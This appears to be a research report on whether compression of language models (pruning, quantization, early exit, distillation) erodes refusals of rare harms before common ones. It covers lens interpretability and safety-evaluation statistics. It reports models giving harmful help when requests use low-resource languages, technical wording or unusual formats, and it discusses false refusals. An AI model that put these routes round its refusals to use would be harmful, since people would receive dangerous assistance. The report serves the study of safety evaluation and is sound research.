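# Whether refusals of rare harms depend on later layers and break first when a language model is compressed

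## The hypothesis and the background it needs

Large language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, especially requests for help with causing serious harm. Many of these models are later compressed, which makes them smaller or reduces the computation they do per token. One hypothesis is that a compressed model loses its refusals of rare dangerous requests before its refusals of common ones, because language models work out rare concepts late in their computation and compression does most of its damage there.

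Suppose one user asks an assistant how to build a bomb, and another asks how to prepare a poison, using a name for it that appears only in a few specialist journals. The word "bomb" is common in news, in fiction and in the requests that developers use to teach refusal. Nothing in the wording of the second request looks dangerous, so the model has no reason to refuse until it connects the name with the substance and the substance with its effects. An assistant with enough chemical knowledge may refuse both users. According to the hypothesis, a compressed version would still refuse the first user but begin to help the second.

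### How a token passes through the layers

Nearly all current assistants are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with eight billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can take up the fact that "river" stands nearby. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately, and often retrieves factual knowledge. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. If h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and A(ℓ) and M(ℓ) for what the attention and feed-forward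 parts of that layer contribute, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ),

and so, going back to the vectors h(0) at the bottom of the stack,

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + … + [A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)].

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). After the last layer, an output head converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the next one. Inference has two phases: prompt processing, in which the model reads the request, and decoding, in which it writes the reply. Every token goes through the full stack in both phases unless someone has changed the model.

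Since all layers write into the same stream, a researcher can also apply the output head to the vector at an intermediate layer and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version, the tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a learned linear map because middle layers may encode information differently from the last one.

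Such readings can change more than once between the early and late layers. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an older 32-layer Llama model is completing a piece of computer code. The correct next token, "range", is the top prediction as early as layer 7, loses that place between layers 22 and 26, and then regains it. The model could be said to resolve this token at layer 7 or at layer 26, depending on whether "resolve" means that the answer has appeared or that it has stopped changing. Anyone making a claim about how many layers a concept needs has to specify which meaning they intend.

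### How a model comes to refuse

Developers add most refusal behaviour after the main training run on general text. In the simplest method the model imitates examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a training set that mixes ordinary instructions and answers with harmful requests, each paired with a safe refusal. Training minimises

L = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎) ],

where x is the request, y the model reply and π the probability that the model assigns to the next token. In words, training raises the probability of each token of the example reply, given the request and the tokens before it. The formula contains no term for harm. A refusal is one more text to imitate, and a harm that never occurs among the examples will meet with a refusal only if the model generalises from those that do.

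*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares plain imitation with two other methods. One trains on examples that include a chain of reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and the other on pairs of replies of which one is marked as preferable. The imitation set combines 16,000 harmless prompts with 4,000 from a safety collection, which suggests how few examples may have to represent every kind of harm. After imitation training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring model rewards them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used to reward a model for correctly refusing, and that for GPT-5 it moved to a reward r = h · s, where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply therefore gets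 no reward, however helpful it is.

The newer reward makes refusals harder to count. A refusal here is a reply that declines to give the harmful help requested. A model OpenAI trained in the newer way may respond to a doubtful request with general, harmless information, which is neither a flat refusal nor a failure. Many experiments therefore report an unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer according to a named judge, usually another model. They often also report the rate of false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero.

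### What each kind of compression changes

People compress language models mostly to reduce memory use and cost. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes up about 15 gibibytes when each weight is stored in 16 bits. That is too much for most phones and many laptops. Compression methods differ widely in which part of the computation they affect, and the hypothesis does not apply to all of them in the same way.

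**Early exit** stops the computation after some layer E and applies the output head to h(E), so the output lacks whatever the remaining layers would have added.

**Layer skipping** leaves out chosen layers for chosen tokens, while later layers still run. A small trained component called a router often makes the choice. In *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), the router's choice depends on the token, the layer and the phase of inference, and a small adapter approximates the skipped layer's output. Such a system can skip different layers when reading a request than when answering it.

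**Depth pruning** permanently deletes whole layers, for every token. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) choose which layers to delete by Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter a layer and those that leave it. A layer that barely changes the vectors' direction scores close to zero and is deleted first. The deleted layers need not be the last ones. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model with 24 layers, Dhoka and colleagues removed one layer in the first third of the stack and three near the top. Healing, a short training run on a modest amount of text, usually follows. If that text contains refusals, as theirs does, the healed model's refusals partly reflect this training.

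**Weight pruning** keeps all the layers but sets individual weights, or small groups of them, to zero throughout the model. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights anywhere until it reaches a target share, from patterns such as 2:4, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights.

**Quantization** stores weights, and sometimes the activations that pass between layers, with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the method rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. In the symmetric version that *VLAQuantBench* (2026) sets out, the spacing of a 4-bit grid, its scale s, is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. The computer stores the whole number closest to w/s for each weight w, and multiplies by s to recover an approximate weight.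 Take a group of four weights whose largest is 0.70, so that s = 0.10:

| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.10 | Stored integer | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The smallest weight has been rounded to zero. With 8 bits the divisor is 127 instead of 7, so the grid is much finer and the same weight comes back as roughly 0.039. A single large weight makes the rounding error worse than the small number of bits alone would suggest. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero. Practical formats therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Kurt notes that one 4-bit format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has a scale for every 32 weights.

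Better methods than plain rounding adjust the stored integers so that each layer's output on some sample text stays close to the original. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in this approach. If an input to a layer stays near zero throughout the sample text, even a large error in the weights attached to that input barely affects the layer's output. Other text may produce larger values for that input, and the error then affects the output in full. A plausible inference is that the inputs active on rare topics are among those that stay near zero in the sample text.

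**Distillation** differs from the other compression methods because it trains a new and usually smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the student as matching the teacher's softened outputs, meaning the probabilities the teacher assigns to many possible answers and not only its top choice. Some developers instead train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Either way, the student need not have the teacher's layers. It learns from the behavior that the training text draws out of the teacher, so a refusal that no prompt triggers leaves no direct trace in the data.

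### The argument and what would count against it

The argument for the hypothesis has three premises. In a distribution of words, facts or topics, the head contains the frequent items and the tail contains the rare ones.

- **P1.** Rare concepts take more layers to resolve than common ones.
- **P2.** Refusing a rare harm requires resolving the rare concept first.
- **P3.** Compression damages late computation, or computation that serves the tail, more than the rest.
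- **Conclusion.** In a compressed model, refusals of rare harms fail before refusals of common ones.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify as the same across different contexts, such as the meaning "financial institution" in some uses of "bank". A model has resolved a concept at a given layer if the residual stream there carries that information in a form that later layers can use.

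Much of P1's appeal comes from what Gupta and colleagues call "guess-then-refine". On this account, early layers provisionally predict frequent tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context and are often rarer. However, Gupta and colleagues study tokens that the model is about to write, whereas P1 concerns a concept in the request. It would count against P1 if a rare poison and a common one became recognisable as poisons at the same layer, in a model shown to have learned both. It would also count against P1 if the rare name became recognisable later only because it splits into more tokens, since the delay would then be due to spelling rather than rarity.

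Much of the confusion around P1 comes from the word "deep", which has at least three meanings in this literature. In P1, it means late in the stack of layers. It can also mean that a result needs many steps of computation, each building on the one before. If a single layer near the top of the stack looks up a fact, that lookup is deep in the first sense but shallow in the second. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines whether models with more layers compose more complex computations or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Finally, "deep" can mean far into the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, where they argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. Those tokens still pass through every layer, so safety training that is shallow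 in this sense may still depend on the last layer.

P2 might be false even for the obscure compound, where it seems almost trivial, because a model might refuse for other reasons. For example, it may refuse solely because the request mentions avoiding detection or harming a particular person. Yuan and colleagues describe refusal training as centred on the intent that a prompt implies, which leaves room for such cues. A simple check is to replace the rare name with an invented one. If the model refuses just as often, it was not relying on the concept, and P2 is false for requests of that type. P2 also states only a necessary condition, so a model may resolve the concept and still help.

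P3 contains an "or", and each half supports the conclusion by a different route. If compression mainly damages late computation, the argument needs P1 to connect lateness with rarity. It also needs an unstated premise, that refusals of common harms do not depend on the same late layers. If every refusal took its final form near the top of the stack, an early exit would remove common and rare refusals together. If compression mainly damages the tail, P1 is unnecessary, because rare knowledge is damaged wherever in the stack it lies. The conclusion could therefore be true of a quantized model even if P1 is wrong. For a distilled student, only the second route makes much sense, because the student may have no counterpart to the teacher's late layers.

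A compression method that disturbs early layers as much as late ones, or more, would be evidence against the first half of P3. The right comparison for the second half is less obvious, because models tend to know less about rare things even before compression. Wu and colleagues account for this by computing retention, the compressed model's accuracy on a group of facts divided by the original model's accuracy on the same group. The same can be done with refusals. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 common harmful requests and 60 of 100 rare ones, and after compression it refuses 76 and 48. The compressed model refuses fewer rare requests than common ones, but so did the original, and retention is 0.80 in both groups. Equal retention like this, or higher retention for rare harms, would be evidence against the second half of P3.

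The conclusion depends on what "fragile" means. A refusal can be fragile in the sense that a small disturbance turns it into compliance. The refusal margin, which is how far a model is from switching on a given request, measures this. A refusal can also be fragile in the sense that it is among the first to change as compression increases, and the conclusion uses only this second sense. A refusal can be fragile in one sense but not the other. Suppose a common refusal has a margin of 5 units and loses 2 with every layer an engineer removes, while a rare refusal has a margin of 3 and loses half a unit per layer. An equal push overturns the rare refusal more easily, but the common refusal is gone after the third layer is removed, while the rare one survives the removal of the fifth.

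Measuring which refusals change first requires following individual requests. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, counts the decisions that differ from those of the full-precision original, since a stable average can hide changes in single cases. For refusals, this would mean starting with requests that the full model refuses, compressing the model step by step, and recording the step at which it stops refusing each one. If refusals of common harms failed at the same step as refusals of rare harms, or earlier, the conclusion would be false for that model and compression method, whether or not the premises were true.

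## What counts as a rare harm, and how safety evaluations treat rarity

To see which refusals fail first, an experimenter needs a list of rare harms and a list of common ones. Which list a harm belongs on depends on where the experimenter counts mentions of it. Newspapers may constantly discuss a weapon that almost no user asks an assistant about, and users may often raise a topic that is missing from the examples used to train the assistant to refuse.

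### Four kinds of rarity

A harm's frequency in a source is the fraction of the source's items (documents, training examples, test requests or conversations) that concern that harm. The harm is rare in that source if its frequency is below a threshold that the researcher states. Four sources matter for the hypothesis.

How often a subject appears in pretraining text, meaning the web pages, books and code of the main training run, affects how well a model learns it. P1 is a claim about this kind of rarity. The subject's frequency in safety training data determines how many refusals on it the model was trained to imitate. Its frequency in evaluation sets affects whether anyone notices a failure, but doesn't change the model unless developers then train against the failures they find. Its frequency in user traffic determines how often a failure would occur in practice.

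Outsiders can rarely count the first two, because developers seldom publish their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) therefore uses a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in for its share of pretraining text. Traffic figures are scarce too. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that a restriction on requests about frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That topic is not a weapons harm, and Anthropic later withdrew the policy, but the figure gives a sense of scale. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three on a topic that rare.

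Severity, the damage that a harmful answer could do, is separate from all four. Fraud is common and usually moderate in its effects, an engineered pathogen is rare and potentially catastrophic, and plenty of rare harms are minor. In OpenAI's work on safe completions, Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, and graded each unsafe answer by how bad the outcome could be and how likely it was. Of the unsafe answers from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, 42.7% carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, a difference that a count of failures alone would have missed.

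A compression experiment could mislead if its rare harms differ in severity from its common ones. If the rare harms were mostly weapons of mass destruction and the common ones mostly petty fraud, refusals of the rare harms might survive more compression simply because developers had trained harder on the severe topics. The rare and common harms should therefore match in severity as closely as possible.

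Some cases do not fit neatly on either list. Several entries in this table are judgments, since nobody has published the counts.

| Case | Pretraining text | Safety training data | Evaluation sets | User traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic weapons topic | General discussion common, technical detail rare | Heavily covered | Heavily covered | Probably rare |
| A common harm in specialist words | Topic common, wording rare | Topic common, wording probably rare | Mostly plain wording | Unknown |
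| A common harm in a low-resource language | Language rare | Language probably rare | Language rare | Rare overall, ordinary for its speakers |

Weapons requests are rare in user traffic but common among safety examples, so whether they count as a rare harm depends on which data the experimenter uses. If practice at refusing protects a refusal, refusals on this topic should be sturdy. In the other two cases, the harm is common and only its wording or language is rare. A count by topic would classify both as common, even though the model has seldom seen the words in those requests. An experimenter should therefore state what is being counted (topics, wordings or languages) and in which data.

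### What the evaluation sets covered

Evaluation sets are the easiest source to count because many are public. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) counted requests by category in ten earlier datasets. They merged the datasets' categories into a list of 44, used GPT-4 to assign each request to a category, and read the requests that fitted none to decide whether to change the list. They repeated this until four of them agreed that the list needed no more changes.

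In the ten datasets, computer intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than their share of requests, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy had far less. The leading categories were represented nearly three times as much as self-harm. Self-harm is a well-known subject, so a harm can be rare in evaluations without being rare elsewhere.

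To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues built a set with 10 requests in each category, 440 in all. The older datasets had too few usable requests in many categories, so the researchers wrote many new ones. They then ran 56 models on the set and used a small fine-tuned model to judge whether each reply gave substantial help.

On average, the 56 models helped with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, crimes against children and sexual crimes, whereas most models readily gave legal advice. Developers disagree about whether an assistant should give legal advice at all, and their policies change. Earlier OpenAI models refused most requests for advice on adult content, but GPT-4o mostly answered them, in line with a policy that OpenAI published in May 2024. A low refusal rate may therefore reflect the developer's policy rather than thin training data, so a test of the hypothesis should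 include only harms that the developer clearly meant the model to refuse.

More recent evidence suggests that severe topics get extra protection. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined requests that models handled very differently. OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals on chemical risks, and Claude 4 Opus refused far more often on biological ones. Claude's higher rate came from classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, so it is weak evidence of what the model alone would have refused.

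Current test sets have a different bias, toward requests that models already handle badly. In its system card for GPT-5.2, the document reporting tests of the model, OpenAI explains that its older tests had become too easy, so it built newer ones around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew difficult requests from real use and from people deliberately trying to provoke failures. This selection helps a developer find faults, but it would complicate a compression study because models probably have small refusal margins on requests they have already failed. Compression might therefore overturn those refusals early whether the harm was rare or common.

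### Why safety training may cover less ground than pretraining

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the best-known argument that refusals have gaps. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If a request relies on such an ability, the model may understand and follow it because its refusal training doesn't generalize to that request. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

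The danger is greatest for subjects that are common enough in pretraining text for the model to be competent but nearly absent from its safety data. The argument does not predict that refusals get steadily weaker as a subject gets rarer, because a model that never learned a very rare subject cannot give much help with it even if it does not refuse. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and warn that larger models may have wider gaps in safety coverage unless developers extend safety training to match.

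They supported the argument by presenting harmful requests in unusual text formats to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which often answered. They had no access to the training data, so they could only say that the safety examples probably lacked such formats. The same paper describes another cause of failure, a conflict between following instructions and staying safe. This conflict can arise even on the most familiar topics, so a harmful answer alone doesn't show that the safety examples left out that kind of request.

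The multilingual results in SORRY-Bench fit the prediction of a dangerous middle range fairly well. Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi. Mistral-7B, which struggled with these languages, gave harmful help 28 to 58 percentage points less often than in English. Gemma-7B, which could converse in them, gave harmful help 55 to 60 points more often. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, stayed within 4 points of its English rate. This evidence is only suggestive because the three models differ in many other ways.

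### Languages, wording and thin categories

Aziz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that refusal falls with frequency. They put harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages to three openly available models of seven to nine billion weights, using 572 harmful test requests per language. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Refusal of harmful requests fell as follows:

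| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The average for medium-resource languages was 78.9%, so most of the drop occurred below the 0.1% threshold. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low throughout, at 9.8% in the low-resource group. Total incomprehension cannot explain many of the failures, because the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample. It tended to label responses as refusals when they were not, which if anything makes the models look safer than they were.

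This experiment relates refusal to the frequency of a language rather than of a harm. A language that is rare on the web is probably also rare in safety data, so the experiment cannot show which shortage is responsible. The three models also differ widely on the same six low-resource languages, so web frequency alone cannot explain the results.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 points lower in Yoruba than in English. It also finds that a low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba often means the model did not understand the request, and recommends reporting comprehension alongside any measure of safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood requests well in all three of the study's languages and rarely gave harmful answers in any, which shows that a model can be safe without poor comprehension. *AfriGuard* (2026)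 adds that a model's output can be so poor that an evaluator mistakes it for a refusal. Similarly, a model that knows nothing about an obscure poison may write a useless answer, which a judge may score as safe.

Unusual wording has a smaller but consistent effect. When Xie and colleagues rewrote their requests with technical terms, all eight models they tested gave harmful help more often, by 8 to 19 points. Uncommon dialects had mixed effects, from 4 points less to 14 points more. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that, in small open models, replacing the single word that most strongly prompted refusal lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, but made the answers only slightly more harmful, by at most 0.04 on one automated judge's scale. Its main recommendation is that safety evaluations control for vocabulary. Tests of the compression hypothesis need this control because rare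 harms tend to come with rare words, so an apparent gap between rare and common harms might be a gap between technical and everyday language.

One experiment shows how training can tie refusal to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) took 256 harmful training requests and five words that often appear in them, including "drug" and "steal". For each word, it trained a separate version of the model, adding an explicit refusal only where the request contained that word. Each version complied less often with harmless requests containing its word, while its compliance with other requests hardly changed. The experiment measured false refusals, so it does not prove that refusals of harmful requests are equally narrow, but it makes it plausible that a dangerous request with none of the familiar words is less likely to be refused.

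The way developers collect safety data can also leave gaps. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates a refusal for each harmful prompt and keeps the prompt only if the refusal passes a check. Some harmful prompts never produce an acceptable refusal, so they drop out of the training set unless the developer fills the gap, for instance by borrowing a neutral refusal from elsewhere. Plausibly, the dropped prompts are often the ones the model was least inclined to refuse, which would leave the data thinnest where refusal is already weak. *StepSafe* (2026) found uneven coverage in the records of AI agents misbehaving that it uses as training data. Its deliberate search for neglected failures added 512 unsafe records and more than tripled the share of failures in responding to incidents, but environmental harm remained essentially uncovered.

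No study found for this report measures how often a harm topic occurs in training data and relates that frequency to how often models refuse it. SORRY-Bench comes close, with request counts and refusal rates for the same 44 categories, but its counts come from evaluation sets rather than training data. The claim that models refuse rarer harms less often, even before compression, therefore rests on analogy with languages and wording.

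### How much attention weapons topics get

Biological and chemical weapons get far more attention in safety evaluations than their likely share of traffic would suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, devotes about 16 pages to them. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Automated tests covered virology and the design of genetic sequences. The card's table of contents lists no section on nuclear weapons, although the broader tests of harmful requests may include some nuclear ones. OpenAI likewise lists biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the areas it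 rates for GPT-5.6, and treats all three models in that family as highly capable in the first two.

However, most of this testing measures whether a model could help a weapons project, not whether it would refuse to. For the expert exercises and some of the automated tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse, because refusals would have hidden the extent of the model's knowledge.

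Anthropic's main tests of refusal are elsewhere in the card. One uses harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. By the thresholds of Aziz and colleagues, Arabic, Hindi and Korean are medium-resource languages and the other four are high-resource, so this test covers no low-resource language. Anthropic also tests longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers towards harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor in these conversations in three areas, including biological weapons. The system prompt used on Anthropic's own website helped to close the gap.

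Much of the protection on weapons topics also lies outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with separate classifiers that detected almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic later retrained the classifiers with narrower rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Users of the product see the combined effect of the classifiers and the model's own refusals, but someone who compresses an openly available model has only the refusals stored in its weights. Refusal rates from a product with such classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how sturdy a model's own refusals are.

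### How many requests a test needs

Ten requests per category give equal coverage but very little precision. Suppose a model refuses 9 of 10. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion in a small sample, runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of requests and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 10 this comes to (1.092 ± 0.267)/1.384, or about 60% to 98%. Even 10 refusals out of 10 are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

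Detecting a change takes many more requests. Suppose the original model refuses 95% of requests about a certain harm and the compressed model 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, with different requests for each model, the experimenter needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 137

requests per model. Covering all 44 SORRY-Bench categories would take about 6,000 requests for each model instead of 440. With only 10 per category, the same formula implies that refusal would have to fall from 95% to below half before the test became reliable.

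The hypothesis is harder to test than this because the test must compare two drops in refusal rate. If the rate for common harms stayed at 95% while the rate for rare harms fell from 95% to 85%, the experimenter would need about 212 requests per model in each group. If the rate for common harms also fell, to 90%, the two drops would differ by only 5 points, and the experimenter would need about 980. A small experiment that finds no difference between rare and common harms is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

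Giving both models the same requests reduces the number of requests needed. If 10% of requests changed from refusal to compliance and none changed the other way, a paired test would need about 76 requests instead of 137. In practice, some will change the other way, because tiny numerical disturbances can flip borderline decisions in either direction. If 12% changed to compliance and 2% to refusal, the test would need about 108 requests.

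For a rare harm it may be difficult to write even that many distinct requests. Rewording a request adds less information than writing a new one, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each request has m versions and the model's responses to them have correlation r, the effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 14 requests in 10 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, 140 prompts carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. Work on rare languages faces the same shortage. *LSR* (2026) describes a safety benchmark for West African languages and a planned expansion to 50 or more requests per language across 8 to 10 kinds of harm. With 50 requests, each kind would have five or six.

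Pooling the categories gives a larger sample, but the average can hide a failure in a single category. If a model refuses 95% of requests in each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and compression eliminates its refusals in one, the overall rate falls by 95/44, or about 2.2 points. With 440 different requests for each model, a fall would have to exceed about 3 points to be statistically significant, so the test could miss the loss of every refusal in that category. Weighting by traffic makes such a loss even harder to detect when the harm is rare. If a harm accounts for one in a thousand harmful requests, losing every refusal of it would lower the average by no more than 0.1 points. Testing each category separately can produce false positives. With 44 tests at the 5% level, about two categories would appear to have changed even if none had.

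Averages often hide uneven results in uncompressed models. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in a different work also called *Safety for Whom?*, tested assistants that see through a user's camera. Gemma 4 E4B gave unsafe responses 54.3% of the time overall, but 62.9% when the person at risk was the user and 50.7% when it was someone else in view. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of this gap of under 2 points came from requests about illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas had equal numbers of requests, the gap in that area would be at least 13 points.

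## Whether rare concepts take more layers to resolve

P1 is the claim that a rare concept takes more layers to resolve than a common one. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that read a model's next-word prediction at every layer and record the layer where its final prediction first appears. Rarer words tend to appear at later layers, but these are words the model is about to write, not words in the request.

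### How a lens reads a layer, and how it can mislead

Written as a formula, the logit lens is

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = W · Norm(h(ℓ)).

Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output, and W is the output head, written as a matrix. A standard formula (the softmax) turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The learned map of the tuned lens consists of a matrix T(ℓ) and an offset b(ℓ), trained separately for each layer:

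TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(T(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)).

Training looks for the T(ℓ) and b(ℓ) that minimise, on average over many texts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ],

where p(v) is the probability that the final layer gives to token v and q(v) is the probability that the lens gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token.

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it systematically gives certain tokens more probability than the final layer does, until the end of the network. The choice of lens can also reverse the result that matters for P1. Gupta and colleagues found that early layers mostly predict very frequent tokens when read with the tuned lens, but mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent when read with the logit lens. They attribute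 this to the logit lens failing to decode early vectors, since a nearly arbitrary pick from tens of thousands of tokens will usually be an infrequent one.

A subtler problem with the tuned lens is that it may rank a frequent word first at an early layer only because the vector there holds little information about the text. If the vector held none, the lens would have to give the same probabilities for every text, and the ones that minimise the average divergence are the average of the model's final probabilities. Suppose that for each of four texts the model finally gives 30% to "the" and 70% to a rarer word, which is different each time. The average is 30% for "the" and 17.5% for each rarer word, so the lens would rank "the" first for all four texts, although the model ranks the rarer word first in each.

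A map of this kind can also miss information that is present in another form. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes an alternative lens. After a given layer, it blocks information from earlier positions but lets the model's own later feed-forward layers complete the prediction. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, this lens nearly reproduced the final prediction from about layer 35 (a loss below 0.01). The tuned lens never came as close, even at the last layer. A word that seems to arrive late under the tuned lens may therefore depend on information that reached the position much earlier.

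### What the tuned lens shows about frequent and rare words

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They counted how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia and sorted the tokens into four groups:

| Tokens by frequency rank | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 23–25% |
| 11–100 | 16–20% |
| 101–1,000 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

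They then gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third at the last. The share from the least frequent group roughly quadrupled over the same layers, starting from about 10%.

About 80% of the first-layer predictions from the top-ten group had changed by the final layer, as had nearly 100% of those from the two least frequent groups. A rare token that ranks first at the first layer is therefore almost always wrong, so early exit can output the wrong rare words as well as miss those that show up later.

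To find out which words need the most layers, Gupta and colleagues recorded the average layer at which the model's eventual prediction first became the top-ranked token. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers.

| What the model is producing | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| A noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| A one-token factual answer | 15 | 20 |
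| The first token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

One of the factual questions was where the Statue of Liberty is, with the answer "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. Multi-token answers needed more layers than one-token answers only when the answers were correct.

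#### Do the checks hold up?

Gupta and colleagues ran several checks for bias in the tuned lens. First, they confirmed that it gives frequent tokens about the same average probability at early layers as the final layer does. This is weak evidence, because a lens that ignored the text and always output each token's average probability would also pass. For a stronger check, they retrained the lens while cutting the influence of the word "the" on training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. If the lens had merely learned to default to "the", the retraining should have stopped it. So early vectors probably lean towards frequent words, though this check covered only one word.

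Their patching experiment does not rely on the lens. In activation patching, a researcher copies a vector from one run of a model into another run and watches what changes. Here the first run classified the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative, and the second answered a multiple-choice question with A, B, C or D. When the researchers copied the vector at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it beyond a certain middle layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The lens had predicted the layer of this switch well in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B. The experiment supports the general picture that a model settles which answers are possible before it chooses among them, but it doesn't test word frequency.

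The last check was a simulated early exit, which compared the top prediction at each layer with the final one. At layer 10, the two were almost twice as likely to match when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. However, the researchers decoded the early predictions with the tuned lens, so any faults in the lens would also affect this check.

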